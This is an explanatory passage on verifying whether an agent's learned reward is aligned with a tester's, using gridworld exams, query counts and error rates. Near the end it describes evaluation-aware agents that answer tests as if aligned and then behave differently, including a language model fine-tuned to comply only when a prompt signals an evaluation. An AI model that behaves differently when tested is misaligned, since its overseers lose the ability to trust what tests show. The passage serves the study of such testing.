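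For the learner whose only feature is white, the detour is optimal only if the weight is zero, which is a warning that a feature may be missing. But if the learner attributes this to demonstrator error and allows a slack of 3.10, it can accept a weight of −1 on white and treat the demonstration as a clumsy attempt to avoid white cells. It will then enter the grey cell and stay there, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true weights.

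## Testing whether another agent's reward lies in the set

A person may want to test an agent that may have learned the wrong reward before relying on it. The half-spaces that teach a reward can also serve as test questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) compare this kind of test to a driving test. The person asks the agent as few questions as possible and passes or fails it based on its answers.

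Testing an agent's reward is easier than learning it because the tester already knows the right answers. She can compute the set beforehand and only needs to check whether the agent's reward belongs to it.

### What counts as aligned

Brown, Schneider and colleagues call an agent ε-value aligned if, from every state, its policy's value is within ε of optimal under the tester's reward. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The definition concerns behaviour, so an aligned agent's reward weights may be very different from the tester's.

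Suppose the agent is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for its own weights w′. It is exactly aligned if every policy that is optimal for w′ is also optimal for the tester. This excludes weights on the boundary of the consistent set, so the test makes the inequalities strict:

w′·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the tester and every action b that is not. It places no condition on two actions that she considers equally good.

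If the tester has one best action in each state, these inequalities describe the aligned rewards exactly. If several actions tie for best in some state, an aligned agent can violate them. Suppose she values three outcomes at 1, 1 and 0. The inequalities require the agent to value both of the first two above the third. An agent with weights (3, 0, 2) always picks the first outcome, which is optimal for her, but it fails the test because it values the third outcome above the second.

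Ties can also let a bad agent pass the test. Suppose action a leads to feature 1, action b leads to a choice between features 2 and 3, and the tester's weights are (1, 0, 0). The vector μ(s, b) is computed by following her own policy after b. If that policy happens to choose feature 2, the test only checks that w′₁ > w′₂. An agent with weights (1, 0, 5) passes, then takes b to reach feature 3, which is worthless to her. To prevent this, she must also check that w′₁ > w′₃.

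### How many questions each kind of access needs

The number of questions depends on what the agent can reveal. The table assumes a rational agent that shares the tester's k features.

| What the agent reveals | Questions in general | In the six-cell grid |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | at most k | 2 |
| Its values V and Q | at most 2k if moves are deterministic | 2 |
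| Its preference between two trajectories | one for each remaining half-space | 2 |
| Its action in a chosen state | up to one for each state | 2 |

An agent that reports its weights gives k numbers in one answer, and the tester checks the inequalities herself. If it reports rewards instead, she asks about states with linearly independent features and solves for the weights. Values give her the rewards too, because

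R(s) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(s′).

In the grid, the value of the exit is w₀, and the Q-value of moving left from the grey cell is w₁ + 0.9w₀. An agent that answers −1 and −2.9 therefore has the weights (−1, −2).

A tester who uses preference questions has to test every non-redundant half-space, because if she skipped one, some misaligned agent would pass. The largest polygon tower would need 604 such questions, although a single report of the agent's three reward weights would be enough. The tester can stop at the first wrong answer, but an aligned agent gives none and so has to answer every question.

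### The exam for the six-cell grid

Suppose the tester's weights are (−1, −3). She turns the two comparisons that teach the wedge into questions:

1. From the top-right cell, is the white detour better than the shortcut through grey? This tests 2.539w₀ − w₁ > 0.
2. From the bottom-left cell, is going straight up to the exit better than bumping into the wall once and then going up? This tests −w₀ > 0.

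The agent passes if it answers yes to both. It must be free to answer "equally good", which counts as a failure.

| Agent's weights | Question 1 | Question 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −300) | detour | straight up | pass |
| (−1, −2) | shortcut | straight up | fail |
| (1, −1) | detour | bump first | fail |
| (0, −1) | detour | equally good | fail |

The second agent would take the shortcut, which loses 0.41 under the tester's reward. The third would wander among the white cells forever and lose 5.90 when starting from the top-right cell. The fourth might do the same, depending on how it breaks ties. If the fourth agent had to choose an answer to question 2, it could pass by luck.

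### Tests that see only actions

For agents that reveal only their actions, Brown, Schneider and colleagues propose heuristic tests. One checks the agent's actions in the states that produced the remaining half-spaces. Another adapts SCOT, the set-cover teaching algorithm, and checks the agent's actions in the states that SCOT would demonstrate. A third checks critical states, where the best action is better than the average action by more than some threshold.

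These tests can produce false positives, where a misaligned agent passes, and false negatives, where an aligned agent fails. We can calculate both rates for the six-cell grid if the tester's weights are (−1, −3) and every direction of the agent's weights is equally likely.

| Test | Misaligned agents that pass | Aligned agents that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The two preference questions | 0% | 0% |
| Action in the top-right cell | 40% | 0% |
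| Actions in the top-right and bottom-left cells | 0% | 0% |
| Actions in critical states, threshold 0.5 | 7% | 0% |

The first heuristic could produce either the second or the third row. Twelve of the grid's inequalities reduce to −w₀ ≥ 0, and the algorithm that removes duplicates keeps only one. If it keeps the one from the top-right cell, the tester asks only about that cell. An agent with weights (1, −1) moves down from there, as the tester wants, but then never exits. If the algorithm keeps an inequality from the bottom-left cell, the tester sees whether the agent exits. All twelve inequalities constrain the weights in the same way, but they are not interchangeable as questions about actions, because the agent follows its own plan after the first move.

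SCOT gives the second row if it demonstrates single moves. If it demonstrates the whole walk from the top-right cell, the tester asks about all four cells on that walk and makes no errors.

The critical-state test omits the top-right cell because the best move there beats the average by only 0.40. The test therefore passes agents whose rewards make grey between 1 and 2.539 times as bad as white. These agents wrongly take the shortcut from the top-right cell, but this lowers their return by only 0.41.

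Brown, Schneider and colleagues evaluated heuristic and approximate tests in a wide range of gridworlds and in a driving task with continuous states. When states are continuous, a test built from sampled states can miss a half-space and pass an agent that violates it.

Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, reimplemented the method and repeated the gridworld experiments. They report high accuracy and low rates of both errors with few questions. The result also held with more actions and with a non-linear mapping from features to rewards. These results support the heuristics, but the exact test's guarantee still requires a reward that is linear in the weights.

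### Accepting small losses

A tester who tolerates a loss of 0.5 should pass the agent with weights (−1, −2). Dropping question 1, where the two routes differ by only 0.41 under her weights, would make the exam too lenient, because question 2 alone would also pass an agent with weights (−1, 5). That agent enters the grey cell and stays there, so from the top-right cell it gets a return of −28 instead of −4.10.

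She needs to replace it with a less demanding question. She can ask whether the white route from the bottom-middle cell to the exit is better than the equally long grey one. The two routes differ by 1.80 under her weights, and preferring the white one requires only w₁ < w₀. Together with question 2, this question passes the agents that lose at most 0.41 and fails those that could lose more than 0.5.

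She could instead make the exam stricter by asking whether the agent ranks the five-cell white route above the shortcut, and the shortcut above a six-cell white route. Only agents whose ratio of grey to white is between 2.539 and 3.195 pass. No misaligned agent passes, but 81% of the aligned ones fail. The stricter exam might still make sense where a misaligned agent would do great damage.

*Value Alignment Verification* also considers testers whose values are implicit, meaning they can't write down a reward. Such a tester can still judge pairs of trajectories and check the agent's answers against her own. If her judgements fit several rewards, she can mark a question reliably only when all of those rewards imply the same answer.

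### A fixed number of questions for infinitely many environments

An agent that passes the grid's exam is guaranteed to behave well only in that grid. For example, the agent with weights (−1, −300) passes, but elsewhere it would take even a 30-cell white route.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove that two queries can be enough to verify approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and rewards, even if the actions and transitions differ. Amin and Singh's work on learning rewards shows how this is possible. They used gambles in which the best and worst states become traps.

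Suppose the tester would leave a given state for the gamble only if the chance of reaching the best state were above 10%. She builds one environment where that chance is 11% and another where it is 9%. An agent that gambles in the first and stays in the second must place the state's value between 9% and 11% of the way from the worst state's value to the best state's.

Each environment can test every state at once, with a different chance for each, so two environments are enough however many states there are. The tester already knows where each switching point should be, so she only checks either side of it, whereas Amin and Singh's observer has to search for it.

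If every reward is within t of hers, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 2t/(1 − γ) in any never-ending task with these states. At t = 0.001, this bound is 0.02 for γ = 0.9 and 0.2 for γ = 0.99, so she has to decide how large γ may be in future tasks before she chooses t.

Each query asks for the agent's action in every state of an environment, so an environment with 1,000 states requires about 1,000 answers. The tester must be able to impose any transitions she likes, including traps and lotteries, and the agent must understand them and plan perfectly. If the agent shares her features and can report its weights, she can test alignment with a single question. Weights that are a positive multiple of hers are aligned in every environment.

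### Does the agent act on the reward it reports?

All of these tests rely on the agent answering according to the reward it acts on. An agent that acts on (1, −1) but answers as if its weights were (−1, −3) will pass the preference test, however many more questions of the same kind it is asked, and then wander forever.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the problem more generally for evaluation-aware agents, whose behaviour depends on some signal correlated with being tested. The signal can be imperfect, and the agent needn't intend to deceive, since a failure to generalise beyond test-like inputs has the same effect. Santos-Grueiro proves that if agents can be evaluation-aware, passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that an agent belongs to a class of agents that comply under those tests, some of which may behave differently elsewhere.

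To show that such agents exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model complied perfectly with those prompts but behaved differently when the prompt only implied an evaluation. Because Santos-Grueiro deliberately trained the model to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show how often the behaviour arises without such training.

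The two-environment test looks especially easy for an agent to recognise as a test, because few real tasks consist of traps and lotteries. A failure is still informative, but to trust a pass, the tester needs either a reason to think the agent can't recognise the test or evidence from the agent's internals.

### Do they share features and a map?

An agent's reward may also depend on something that the tester's features leave out. Suppose its weights are (−1, −3), but it gets an extra 5 for each visit to the top-right cell. Both routes in question 1 visit that cell once and neither route in question 2 visits it, so the bonus doesn't change the agent's answers and it passes. It then stays in the top-right cell forever, bumping against the wall, and loses the tester 5.90. The tester would have caught this by asking which action the agent takes in that cell.

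Action questions have the opposite weakness, because they can fail an agent with exactly the right weights. If its map wrongly shows a wall blocking the bottom row, the agent takes the shortcut and fails. A preference question shows the agent both routes, so the answer depends only on its reward. Action questions test the reward, the map and the planning together, which is closer to what the tester will depend on.

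People also have faulty or simplified models of their environment. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) considers a person who ignores notches in a gridworld that would let her reach another goal. A learner that assumes she knows about the notches may conclude that she prefers the goal she chose, even though the other is worth more to her. A test based on that conclusion would reject the agents that serve her best. The paper proposes inferring her reward and her model of the environment together.

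Mahmud et al. try to catch feature errors by asking for explanations. In their framework, REVEALE, an agent first learns a reward from demonstrations, and the demonstrator then checks which features the reward depends on. If dogs appear in a car's demonstrations only together with pedestrians, the car could have learned to stop for either one, and an explanation that gives dogs a low weight shows that it learned to stop for pedestrians. For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to the features is w′, so one such explanation gives the tester the weights. She doesn't have to trust the agent's own report if she computes the gradient from the reward function that the agent actually uses.

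### Whose half-spaces?

The tester can also set up the test incorrectly. If she reads the agent's weights but assumes γ = 0.5 when the agent plans with γ = 0.9, she sets the threshold at 1.375 instead of 2.539 and wrongly passes the agent with weights (−1, −2). If she is mistaken about her own preferences and reverses the sign of even one half-space, every aligned agent fails.

Even a correct test checks an agent against only one person's reward. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) cites the driving test but assumes no single true reward, because the human and the robot each have their own. In the grid, a person with weights (−1, −2) wants an agent that takes the shortcut, but that agent fails the test written by someone with weights (−1, −3). If the two people have to share an agent, someone must choose which person's test to use.
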